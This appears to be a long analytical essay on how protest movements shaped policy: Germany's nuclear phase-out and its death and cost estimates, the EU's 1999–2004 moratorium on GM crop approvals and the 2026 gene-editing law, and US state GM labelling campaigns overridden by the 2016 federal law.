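| Version | Years of data | Extra deaths a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, January 2020 | 2010–2017 | about 1,100 | $12 billion |
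| Jarvis's thesis, late 2020 | 2010–2019 | about 700, or 370 from monitors | €3 billion (range €1.4–8.7 billion) |
| Published article, 2022 | 2010–2019 | none given in its summary | €3–8 billion |

Most of the fall in the monetary cost comes from the value placed on each death, not from the number of deaths. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues attributed over 70% of the $12 billion to deaths, which implies at least $7.6 million per death. The thesis uses €2.56 million, a value from earlier European research, with €6.7 million as an alternative. The choice of value affects the total more than any other assumption.

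The thesis's conclusion still gives 1,100 deaths, apparently left over from the earlier draft, but its tables show 700. The lower figure is better, though the monitor readings suggest that even 700 may be too high.

The study compares the closures with a Germany in which the reactors kept running, so none of these figures measures what the protesters caused. Under the 2002 law, the oldest reactors, which dated from the 1970s, would have reached their 32-year limit by about 2012, so the 2011 decision brought forward far fewer closures than the study counts. The movement as a whole is responsible for more of the cost, because it also produced the 2002 law.

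### The case for the phase-out

Supporters reply first that closing reactors removed the risk of a catastrophe. Jarvis calculates that the closures would pay for themselves if they prevented a 10% chance of an accident as bad as Fukushima, which cost up to about €640 billion, because closing the reactors cost €63 billion (€3 billion a year for 21 years). The thesis cites an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of producing such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors. If its reactors were as dangerous as the average, its risk over 21 years would have been between 0.4% and 1%.

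By this calculation the closures cost far more than they saved. Even when Jarvis multiplied the assumed cost of accidents and waste by ten, the benefit was only €2 billion a year. People may still reasonably give extra weight to a disaster that could empty a region. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out, but Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that many of them did not know about the deaths from coal, which are hard to trace to any one power station. The closures also reduced new nuclear waste, though Germany has yet to find a permanent site for its existing waste.

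Renewable energy gives the movement's supporters a stronger argument. Activists had promoted wind and solar power since the 1970s, when most experts thought they could never supply much of a country's electricity. In 2000 the coalition of the SPD and Greens passed a law that guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price and priority on the grid. Rainer Baake, who helped design the first phase-out law, told Appunn (2023), in *Q&A*, that he and his colleagues wanted to keep the phase-out from increasing fossil power. Renewables grew from about 6% of electricity consumption in 2000 to 52% in 2023, according to The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal*. Citizens and their cooperatives owned 40% of the country's renewable capacity in 2019.

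The guaranteed price also gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger factories, and solar panels get cheaper as companies make more of them. Cheaper panels for the rest of the world were a side effect of the activists' push for solar power in Germany, and perhaps the most valuable result of the whole movement. German households paid for the renewable subsidies, which made up about a quarter of their electricity price by the late 2010s. It is uncertain how much of the fall in panel prices was due to Germany, because Chinese manufacturers and other countries' subsidies also contributed. A conservative-led government had also introduced a more modest version of the guaranteed price in 1991, before the Greens had any national power.

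Coal's share of German electricity did fall, from 43% in 2011 to 23% in 2020. It also did not jump after the last reactors closed. In March 2023, coal supplied 25% of electricity and nuclear power 5%. A year later, coal supplied 24%, and renewables had risen from 53% to 60%. Monthly figures depend a good deal on the wind, but coal use over the whole year was the lowest in 60 years.

These facts count against the predictions of shortages and a lasting return to coal. But Jarvis and colleagues asked how much further coal use would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open, and these facts don't settle that. It was physically possible for Germany to subsidise solar panels and keep its reactors, and the new renewable power would then have replaced more coal. The movement can therefore take credit for the subsidies, but they don't cancel the harm from the closures. Politically, the two policies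 were harder to separate, since the same small party pressed for both.

### Could coal have gone first?

Germany almost certainly would not have given up coal instead of nuclear power in 2000. Renewable power was still expensive, and most countries that have decided to give up coal did so only after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Coal mining had employed people in several German states for two centuries, and its workers had considerable political influence. Nuclear power had a much smaller workforce and faced a mass movement of a kind that did not yet exist against coal.

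In 2020 parliament passed a law to end coal power by 2038, while six reactors were still running. That year Rainer Moormann and Anna Veronika Wendland, two researchers who campaign for nuclear power, proposed keeping those six open until 2030 and closing the lignite plants of North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state. They estimated that this would cut Germany's total emissions by 10%. The SPD and the Greens opposed nuclear power, and the utilities had already planned for closure and did not want to change their plans. But parliament could have changed the dates, and in a 2022 survey 78% backed keeping the last reactors open temporarily. The most plausible missed opportunity was therefore to extend the life of the newest reactors before their owners had let staff and fuel contracts go.

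### Compensation and policy in 2026

The utilities had agreed to the first phase-out but not the second. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the 2011 law was partly unconstitutional because it did not compensate them properly. In 2021 the government settled with four companies for about €2.4 billion. The money covered electricity allowances from 2002 that they could no longer use. It also covered investments they had made in the few months when the 2010 extension was in force, so Merkel's government had increased the compensation by changing course twice in a year.

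Her party now regrets the decision. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also of the CDU, called the phase-out "a serious strategic mistake" in a speech reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*. But in March 2026 he told reporters that the phase-out could not be reversed, according to DW. His coalition partner, the SPD, opposes reversing it, so he would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany, which he refuses to work with.

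Some former plant managers disagree with Merz and wrote to the government in June 2026 that restarting reactors was technically feasible (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Companies, however, show little interest. When Katherina Reiche became energy minister in 2025, she ruled out conventional reactors because firms doubted that any pro-nuclear decision would outlast one parliament (Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*). Small factory-built reactors are the usual alternative, but n-tv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that experts in her ministry doubt they are ready for the market.

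The government has not abandoned the nuclear industry entirely. In November 2026 it was seeking a stake in the nuclear fuel company Urenco, possibly for military purposes too, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026). Much of Europe is returning to nuclear power, and Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany's course as the big open question.

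German opposition to nuclear power has softened without clearly reversing. A year after the last reactors closed, 51.6% of Germans thought the closures had come too early. But in 2022, at the height of the energy crisis, 52% had opposed building new reactors. The operators of the closed reactors are unwilling to reopen them, so regret about the 2023 closures does not easily lead to a change in policy.

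## GM crops in Europe: how small protests led to a halt in approvals

The European Union suspended approvals of GM crops less than three years after the first GM soya arrived, though opponents never marched in numbers comparable to those of Germany's movement against nuclear power. That movement took 25 years to get from the occupation at Wyhl to an agreed phase-out.

Before the protests, the EU was moving towards looser rules on GM organisms. Directive 90/220, a 1990 law, required companies to get permission before releasing them. In 1993 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out to loosen the law, arguing that strict rules put European firms at a disadvantage against American and Japanese ones. Ingmar von Homeyer, in *The Revision of the Direction on the Deliberate Release*, judges that the Commission would have settled on much weaker rules if several national governments had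 not pressed it. Its original plan is therefore a fairly good guide to what would have happened without the opposition.

### Mad cow disease, soya and a cloned sheep

After years of telling shoppers that beef was safe, the British government admitted on 20 March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Two weeks later, on 3 April, the EU approved GM soybeans, according to the trade news site Just Food.

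Shipments followed that autumn. American farmers first planted the soya commercially in spring 1996, so the March 1996 date that Harrison's *Go Mobilize* gives for the arrival of GM crops is too early for it. Exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and manufacturers used soya in a large share of processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid GM soya. In February 1997, newspapers reported the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

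Press coverage of GM food grew quickly and became more hostile. Harrison thinks the hostile tone affected opinion more than the amount of coverage did. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

Campaigners gave journalists some of their stories. Activists dressed as superheroes took over a Monsanto office, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. These protests were small, but journalists covered them widely. Opposition was much broader in Austria, where more than 1.2 million people, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food in April 1997.

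Mad cow disease made this easier, but it does not explain the differences between countries. Britain had by far the most infected cattle, yet opposition rose by 18 points there and by 30 in Greece. Austria had found no infected cattle when it became one of the first countries to ban a GM crop.

### Why supermarkets gave way

Friends of the Earth and other groups leafleted shoppers and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped them in March 1998. Other large European supermarkets and food manufacturers followed in spring 1999. Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998, with little success.

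Shops had little reason to defend the early GM crops, because the only benefit to shoppers was, at best, slightly cheaper food. People were more willing to accept genetic engineering in medicine, where they could see what they gained. Some shoppers did care about price, though. In 1996 British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato paste for less than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until they withdrew it.

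Substitutes were also easy to find. Manufacturers could buy soya from Brazil, where GM varieties were not yet legal, or use another ingredient.

An invented example shows how a supermarket might have weighed the choice. Suppose it earns 3p on each packet of its own biscuits, and each packet contains 2p worth of GM soya. Non-GM soya costs 10% more, which would cut the profit to 2.8p. If the supermarket keeps the GM soya and loses more than one in 15 of its biscuit buyers, it earns less than it would by switching. It would probably switch to avoid even a smaller loss of buyers, because a customer who leaves over biscuits may take the rest of the weekly shopping elsewhere.

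In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro stress how the food business was organised. Monsanto sold seed to farmers and hardly dealt with the public. Supermarkets competed for shoppers every day and put their own names on many products, but had no stake in whether Monsanto succeeded. Campaigners could therefore damage the market for GM crops by putting pressure on companies that had little to lose by giving in.

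The shops acted before any law required them to, which is close to the direct-effect model. But Harrison warns against giving the supermarket campaigns too much credit for the later halt in approvals, because governments had begun to ban GM crops before the supermarket Iceland acted. The withdrawals strengthened that trend, showed ministers that consumers preferred conventional food, and left seed companies with fewer buyers to defend them.

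### How a minority stopped approvals

Under the 1990 law, a company applied to the authorities of one EU country. If the authorities were satisfied, they passed the application to the Commission and the other governments. Any government could object, and the Commission complained in 1995 that every product so far had drawn at least one objection.

The Commission then put a draft decision to a committee of national officials, which voted by qualified majority. Larger countries had more votes, and from 1995 a proposal needed 62 of the 87. If it fell short, the decision went to national ministers in the Council, who could approve the product by the same majority but reject it only unanimously. If they did neither, the Commission could approve it alone. The country that had received the application then issued the final consent, which applied throughout the EU.

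These rules at first favoured approval. In 1996 the Council considered an insect-resistant maize made by the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis. Only France, of the 15 governments, supported it, but the Council did not reject it unanimously. The Commission consulted its scientific committees, which found no problem, and approved the maize that December.

Austria, Luxembourg and Italy responded with national bans, using an emergency clause in the 1990 law. Italy later lifted its ban. In November 1997 the Commission asked the committee to overturn the other two, but Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Britain also withheld their support, so the proposal did not get a qualified majority. The Commission could have taken Austria and Luxembourg to court but decided not to because it feared a political backlash.

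France then changed sides. In early 1997 its conservative government allowed imports of the maize but refused to let farmers grow it. A new left-wing government permitted cultivation that November, but suspended approval of crops such as oilseed rape that can breed with wild plants. The suspension affected the whole EU, because companies had submitted several of those crops through France. Even after the Commission approved them, French officials had to sign the final consent, and they refused. Von Homeyer points out that they had no legal basis for refusing.

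More restrictions followed in autumn 1998. Greece banned a GM oilseed rape, and the British and Danish governments negotiated voluntary pauses with the industry. That October the EU approved two GM carnations, the last new GM plants it would approve for more than five years.

Governments made their refusal explicit at a Council meeting in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999. Europaudvalget's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary document, reproduces two declarations. In the first, five governments promised to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. In the second, seven others promised not to authorise any product until it had been shown not to harm health or the environment.

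| Position in June 1999 | Governments | Votes out of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend new approvals | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | 30 |
| Approve nothing until shown to be harmless | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 39 |
| Signed neither declaration | Britain, Ireland, Portugal | 18 |

The first five governments were a blocking minority on their own, because the other ten had only 57 votes, five short of a qualified majority. However, a chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004) describes them as a blocking minority only after Belgium and Austria joined them.

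The Commission could still have approved crops on its own, as it had in 1996, but by 1999 it was unwilling to. It put applications on hold after new research suggested that GM maize might harm a species of butterfly. *UK rejects total ban on GM crops* (Castle and Brown, 1999) quoted its spokesman as saying that "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". The Commission also needed the same governments to agree to its new law on GM crops. The voting rules let a minority of governments withhold consent, but the halt also depended on the Commission's fear of overriding that minority.

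No one could call the halt a formal ban, because the 1990 law did not allow one. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that it would be a *de facto* moratorium although "legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). Some governments were also less hostile to the technology than they sounded. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* notes that the Commission was still reviewing applications submitted through countries that were reluctant to approve new products.

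### How much credit campaigners deserve

Distrust after mad cow disease was probably the largest influence that campaigners did not control. Other food scares added to this distrust. Shortly before the June 1999 meeting, Belgium found dioxin, a toxic chemical, in its eggs and poultry. An American news report that December, republished by the IATP, a US farm policy institute, said such scandals had led European politicians to stop approvals.

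But distrust could have led to a milder response. *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) describes how Japan's government also tightened its safety and labelling rules under public pressure, but calmed the dispute without disrupting trade with North America. Opponents in Europe had more places to apply pressure. They needed to persuade only a few of 15 governments, and a strict country could keep its own ban while the others argued. Companies facing different rules in each country then had a reason to accept stricter common ones.

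Green parties helped in some of those countries. By June 1999, Greens ran the environment ministries in France, Italy, Finland and Germany. But only two of the five governments that called for a suspension, those of France and Italy, included Greens. Finland and Germany signed the milder declaration. Austria had imposed its ban without Greens in government, and France had started to change its position before Greens took office there. Other politicians began the halt, and Green ministers probably made it firmer and longer.

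Farm interests are a less convincing explanation. European farmers could gain if a moratorium kept out American maize, and some farmers joined the protests. But Harrison found no alliance between environmentalists and businesses seeking protection from imports, and thinks farmers in the coalition had important motives other than money. The halt also hurt European companies that wanted to sell GM seed, such as Germany's AgrEvo. Livestock farmers needed imported soya, which the EU kept buying.

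Campaigners connected a general distrust of food regulators to a product that most people had never heard of in 1995. They also won over supermarkets and took governments to court. *Towards meaningful moratorium on GMO* reports that Greenpeace and another group, Ecoropa, obtained an injunction in France against further cultivation of the Novartis maize. Without the campaigners, Europe would probably still have required labels, and a few countries might have banned particular crops, but a halt of more than five years seems much less likely. This fits the joint-effect model, since the protests succeeded where the public was already uneasy and some ministers were willing to act.

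### Field trials and crop destruction

The number of GM field trials in Europe fell from a peak of 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison believes activists contributed by destroying trial crops. Many did so in secret, which suggests they wanted to make research more expensive, not only to get publicity. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. More mainstream groups kept working with the activists, and courts acquitted many of those who were tried.

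But the moratorium began during the same years. A company has little reason to test a crop in Europe if it cannot expect to sell it there, so many of the trials would have ended even if nobody had destroyed them. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare places with similar markets and rules but different amounts of destruction. From the totals alone, we can conclude only that destruction may have sped up a decline that the market and the halt in approvals would have caused anyway.

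Destroying trials also removed evidence about the risks campaigners said they feared. Britain used its voluntary pause to gather some of that evidence. In large farm trials published in 2003, fields of weedkiller-resistant beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, while fields of resistant maize had more. The differences came from how farmers used weedkiller, not from any poison in the plants. The delay therefore gave both sides better information than they had in 1999.

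### The end of the moratorium

The EU replaced the 1990 law in 2001 and added detailed labelling and tracing rules in 2003. Companies had to monitor approved crops and renew their approvals at least every ten years. Manufacturers had to label food made from GM plants even if no altered DNA remained in it. Campaigners had helped turn an attempt at deregulation into some of the strictest GM rules in the world.

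Approvals resumed on 19 May 2004, when the Commission allowed the company Syngenta to sell imported GM sweetcorn, fresh or tinned, but not to grow it in Europe (Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004)). Harrison dates the end of the moratorium to 2002, about two years too early.

Governments had not become much more favourable. According to GMWatch's *Health fears over GM corn as Britain backs US imports*, six countries supported the sweetcorn, six opposed it and three planned to abstain. The Council again could not decide, but this time the Commission used its power to approve the product. It could now point to the stricter law, and it was under pressure from a trade dispute.

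The United States and Canada had brought that dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and Argentina joined them a day later. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. The WTO panel ruled that a general *de facto* moratorium had operated between June 1999 and August 2003 (summarised in WTO, 2006). August 2003 was when the WTO set up the panel, not when the halt ended. The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments.

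The decision did little to bring GM crops into European fields. The panel had objected to delays, which the EU could end while keeping its strict approval system. By December 2010 the EU had authorised 34 GM products since the panel began, as it told the WTO (2010), but nearly all were for import. National bans were also hard to remove. In June 2005 the Council had voted by qualified majority to keep bans or restrictions on eight products in five countries, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005). Ministers had never before reached such a majority against the Commission on GM products.

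A 2015 law gave these governments a more secure legal way to refuse GM crops. A country could now ban farmers from growing an approved GM crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without showing that the crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries and parts of two others used this opt-out.

The only GM crop still grown in the EU is MON810, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain. In 2018 farmers in Spain and Portugal planted about 121,000 hectares of it, while American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of GM crops.

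Animal feed is the main exception to Europe's rejection of GM crops. The EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for its livestock, most of it GM, as well as GM maize. The sweetcorn approved in 2004 came from a maize line whose grain had been in European feed since 1998, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). Producers have to label GM feed, but shops do not have to label meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it. Replacing so much soya would be expensive, and most shoppers do not know that livestock eat GM feed, so supermarkets have faced much less pressure over feed than they did over GM ingredients.

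### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Gene editing, a newer technique, has reopened the dispute. It can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without leaving any foreign gene in the plant. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants came under the existing GM law. Breeders therefore faced the same approval process that had kept almost every GM crop out of European fields.

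In July 2023, the Commission proposed a separate law for edited plants and plants that have received a gene from a species they could naturally breed with. If regulators confirm that a plant has only a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced, it falls into category 1 and they will treat it much like a conventional plant. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2 and still need approval under the GM rules.

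Campaigners kept one important restriction. Plants that resist weedkiller or produce insecticide cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Those were the main traits of the GM crops that Europeans rejected in the 1990s.

The vote among governments on 21 April 2026 was close. Six countries opposed the law and three, including Germany, abstained, according to minutes of the Council of the EU. To pass, the law needed support from at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The nine countries that withheld support had about a third of the population, and the law would have failed if Greece had joined them.

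Parliament and the Council finished adopting the law on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then. The Commission also has to decide how companies will prove that a plant belongs in category 1.

Two lawsuits could still change the outcome. Slovakia is challenging the law at the Court of Justice, and a German organic plant-breeding association and others are challenging it at the EU's General Court (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). The campaign group SAFE (2026) supports Slovakia's argument that the new law conflicts with the 2018 ruling. That argument looks weak on its own, because the judges were interpreting a law that Parliament and the Council had the power to change. The plaintiffs would have a stronger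 case if they could show that the new rules violate the EU's treaties.

Opponents of GM crops have kept most of what they won in the 1990s but have not fully extended it to newer GM crops. GMWatch's *Review 606*, written from the opponents' side, acknowledges that the industry has won looser rules for these newer crops but has not managed to roll back restrictions on older ones.

### Trade, research and farming

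The moratorium moved some trade elsewhere. Tiberghien and Papic report that the EU shifted much of its soya and maize buying from the United States to Brazil and Argentina. American exporters had particular trouble with maize. According to Times Higher Education's *WTO case on GMOs*, GM varieties made up about 35% of the American crop, but farmers and traders kept only 1 to 2% of the total separate. Almost any shipment could therefore contain a variety that Europe had not approved. The shift was not a move away from GM crops, because Argentina was already growing GM soya and Brazil later legalised it.

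Research also moved away from Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops meant only for Europe. In 2013 it gave up seeking European approval for a potato that resisted late blight, a disease farmers control by spraying fungicide repeatedly. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance in Europe. Some investment would have gone to America anyway, since farmers there were buying far more GM seed.

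European farmers' losses are harder to estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, GM crops reduced pesticide quantity by 37% and raised yields by 22%. The gains were larger in poorer countries and for insect-resistant crops, so Europe could not have expected the same average gains. In 2016 the US National Academies found that insect-resistant crops had reduced insecticide use, but that national yields of maize, soybeans and cotton had not risen noticeably faster since GM varieties arrived.

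Europe's loss from going without the GM crops available in the 1990s was therefore probably modest. Insect-resistant maize is most useful in places such as parts of Spain, where the corn borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into the stalks, is common. Weedkiller-resistant crops save work but do not reliably reduce spraying. Harrison considers the protests effective but agrees that Europe regulated GM crops too strictly. The scientific consensus is that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones.

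The larger loss may be the crops that companies abandoned or never started, such as BASF's potato. No one can measure that loss well, because many of those crops might have failed in the field or found no buyers. Supporters of the 2026 law now hope breeders will bring disease-resistant potatoes, among other plants, to Europe.

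## GM food labels in the United States: state victories overridden

### From stopping the crops to labelling the food

American campaigners could not copy Europe's halt in approvals because federal agencies approved GM crops for the whole country, and a few reluctant states could not block them the way a minority of EU governments had. The crops had also spread too far to keep out. By 2012, GM varieties made up more than 80% of the maize, soybeans and sugar beets grown in the United States, according to The LabWorld Group's *Bid to Label Biotech Crops Is Defeated in California*.

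Labels were easier to ask for because people could want to know what they were eating even if they did not believe GM food was dangerous, and states could require labels without waiting for the federal government. The campaign group Center for Food Safety, in its *Statement on the Results of California's Vote on Proposition 37*, cited national polls in which more than 90% of people supported labelling.

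Labels might also reduce GM farming indirectly. If food companies feared that some shoppers would avoid labelled products, they might remove the GM ingredients, as European supermarkets had done with their own brands. Farmers would then have less reason to plant GM seed, so seed companies had almost as much reason to fight a label as a ban.

### Ballot defeats in three states

Oregon voters rejected a labelling measure in 2002 by 70% to 30%. Ten years later, Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most foods with GM ingredients. Supporters initially outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Opponents then spent $45.6 million, including $8.1 million from Monsanto, while supporters spent $8.9 million, according to Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods* (2012). The measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6% in the final count.

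Supporters blamed the advertising for the defeat. In WGBH's *California Rejects Labeling of Genetically Modified Food* (2012), Stacy Malkan, one of the organisers, said "we couldn't get up on the air". The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk (2012), in *Prop 37 Defeated*, agreed that the money had turned the vote, but pointed out that the advertisements worked by changing people's minds. Food Safety News faulted the supporters, saying they had not written or explained their law well.

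In November 2013, voters in Washington state rejected a similar measure, Initiative 522, by 51.1% to 48.9%. Opponents spent $22 million and supporters about $9 million, according to The Columbian's *Grocers' group spends record amid food-labeling fights* (2013). Opponents outspent supporters by about two and a half to one, compared with five to one in California, yet the result was almost the same. Spending more clearly helped the opponents, but doubling their advantage does not seem to have doubled the effect.

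Half of the $22 million came from the Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group whose members included Coca-Cola and Nestlé. It had collected the money from its members without naming them to voters, and the state fined it $18 million. Washington's Supreme Court upheld the fine by five votes to four in January 2022, more than eight years after the public vote (*Washington justices uphold $18M fine in GMO-labeling case*, The Independent).

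Oregon voted again on labelling in 2014, and the measure lost by only 837 votes out of 1.5 million. In SurveyUSA polls, support fell from 54% to 44% between early August and late October, while opposition rose from 16% to 43%. The undecided share shrank by 17 points, so most of the new opponents had probably been undecided.

Support for the nuclear freeze had also been shallow, but it held up when people voted. Most freeze measures were advisory and cost companies nothing, while the labelling measures would have bound some of the country's largest food and seed companies, which had the money to campaign against them for months.

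### How Vermont's law affected the whole country

Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in spring 2014 without a ballot, so there was no advertising campaign aimed at voters. From 1 July 2016, packaged foods made with GM ingredients had to carry a plain statement that they were produced with genetic engineering. Connecticut and Maine also passed laws, but only Vermont's took effect. More seemed likely to follow, since legislators in 25 states introduced 70 labelling bills in 2016 (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018, *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*).

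Vermont has about 0.2% of the American population, but its law mattered to national companies because they make food for the whole country and sell much of it through distributors, who decide where it goes. The Corn Refiners Association's *Cost Impact of Vermont's GMO Labeling Law on Consumers* (2016) complained that the law covered products even if the manufacturer did not intend to sell them in Vermont. It predicted that most national companies would relabel their products everywhere or, more likely, switch to non-GM ingredients. The association represents companies that process maize, most of it GM, so it had an interest in making the law look expensive.

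A hypothetical company sells 100 million boxes of cereal a year at a profit of 50 cents each. It sells about 200,000 of them in Vermont, for a profit of $100,000. Printing, storing and tracking separate boxes for Vermont would cost $600,000 a year. If the company stopped selling there, a distributor might still send a box into the state and expose the company to a penalty. Redesigning all its boxes nationwide would cost $200,000 once, so a national label is the cheapest way to keep selling in Vermont.

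But the company also worries about what the label will do to sales elsewhere. If the label drives away 1% of customers nationally, the company loses $500,000 a year, five times its Vermont profit. And if a second state requires different wording, one box may no longer meet both states' rules. A company in this position would still prefer no labels, but it has good reason to accept a uniform national rule that keeps the label inconspicuous.

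Some large companies, including General Mills and Campbell's, began labelling nationwide. The industry also asked Congress for a federal standard that would replace the state laws.

### What Congress put in its place

President Barack Obama signed the federal law on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's had taken effect. The federal law pre-empted state labelling laws immediately, but manufacturers did not have to follow the national standard until January 2022, so for more than five years neither state nor federal law required GM labels.

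California's 1976 restriction on new reactors survived a legal challenge claiming that existing federal law pre-empted it. Vermont's labelling law had no such protection, because Congress passed a new law specifically to override state rules like it. This kind of backlash is hard for a state campaign to resist, and opponents of state AI laws have also proposed a federal law to override them. Winning in more states does not protect earlier victories, and may give companies more reason to lobby Congress.

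The new law also required less than Vermont's. It covered "bioengineered" food, a word few shoppers knew, and defined this as food that contains genetic material altered in the laboratory in a way that breeding or nature could not achieve. The Food and Drug Administration warned that this definition might leave out foods made from GM soy if no genetic material remained in them, according to JD Supra's *President Obama Signs Federal GMO Law*. Patel and Luo point out in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* that the clause overriding the states used a broader term, "genetically engineered" food. Congress therefore stopped states from requiring labels on a wider range of foods than the federal law itself covered.

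The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote the detailed rules in 2018, and they confirmed the warning. They exempted highly refined foods, such as cooking oil, sugar and corn syrup, if tests could not detect altered genetic material or if the manufacturer used a refining process known to remove it. These foods account for about 70% of GM food ingredients, according to DTN's *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028* (2026). On food that still needed a disclosure, manufacturers could print words or a symbol, but they could instead print only a QR code or a number to text, so shoppers would have to check each product by phone.

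### The lawsuit over the federal rules

Food retailers and campaigners sued the USDA in July 2020. The plaintiffs included Citizens for GMO Labeling and Rural Vermont, according to the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*. Sugar beet growers and the American Farm Bureau Federation joined the case on the government's side.

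A district court ruled in 2022 that the USDA could not lawfully allow codes or text messages as the only form of disclosure, but left the provisions in force while the USDA reconsidered them. On 31 October 2025 a federal appeals court said that the lower court should have struck them down. It also held that the USDA had confused whether a food contains altered genetic material with whether a particular test can find it, since a more sensitive test might find material that an older one missed. The judges let the USDA keep the word "bioengineered" because Congress had used it.

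On 3 August 2026 the district court cancelled both digital options and the exemption for undetectable material, effective 1 January 2028. It refused the USDA's request to keep the digital options until 2029. The Center for Food Safety, in *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), called the order a major victory.

Campaigners could still lose much of what they won. The appeals court noted that the USDA can set a threshold for altered material below which a food needs no label, and a high enough threshold would exempt most refined oil and sugar again. *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (Begley, 2026) quotes a brief in which the government called the agency's mistake "minor" and argued that the agency "could adopt the same rule on remand", meaning after the court sent the matter back. The USDA had planned to publish a proposal in August,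 but late that month it had not yet sent one to the White House budget office for review, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). If no new rule is ready by 2028, manufacturers will have to follow the definition in the 2016 law, which has no detection threshold.

### Defeat or partial win?

The federal law was a defeat for campaigners compared with Vermont's. It replaced a plain statement on the package with an unfamiliar word or a code, left out most GM ingredients and stopped other states from passing stronger labeling laws.

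The more useful comparison is with what would have happened if no state had acted. The federal government had not required GM labels, and the food industry had spent tens of millions of dollars to stop states from requiring them. Congress would probably not have passed any mandatory standard without pressure from Vermont and the fear of more laws like it. By that comparison, campaigners in one of the smallest states helped to win a national requirement, though a weak one. The law also gave them grounds to sue the USDA for requiring too little disclosure. Before 2016, the USDA had no duty to require any.

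It is less clear whether they could have won more. If Vermont's law had lasted another year or two, more companies might have put plain labels on food across the country, and Congress might have found it harder to let them use a code instead. But the law lasted only four weeks, which was too short to show how many would have done so.

### What shoppers thought and bought

The American Association for the Advancement of Science and other scientific bodies had opposed mandatory labels, and critics often argued that shoppers would read them as a warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk tested this by comparing surveys in Vermont with surveys in the rest of the country, three from before Vermont's labels appeared and two from after, with 7,871 responses in all. On a five-point scale, average opposition to GM food fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont and rose slightly elsewhere, from 3.23 to 3.27. Relative to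 the rest of the country, opposition in Vermont fell by about 0.28 points.

The study's headline figure is larger, a 19% fall in opposition, or 0.59 points. It comes from a model that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. The survey averages give reason to doubt it. Opposition in Vermont rose from 3.74 in March 2014 to 4.01 in March 2016, just before the labels, and the model assumes that it would have kept rising without them. Opposition dropped to 3.47 in November 2016 but was back at 3.72 by the following March, almost the same as three years earlier. The surveys also asked different questions in different ways. Interviewers asked Vermonters by phone whether they supported GM food, while the national survey asked people online how much it worried them as a health hazard.

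The labels may therefore have reduced opposition only briefly, or not at all, but there is no sign that they increased it. Critics had feared they would, as had Lusk before doing the study.

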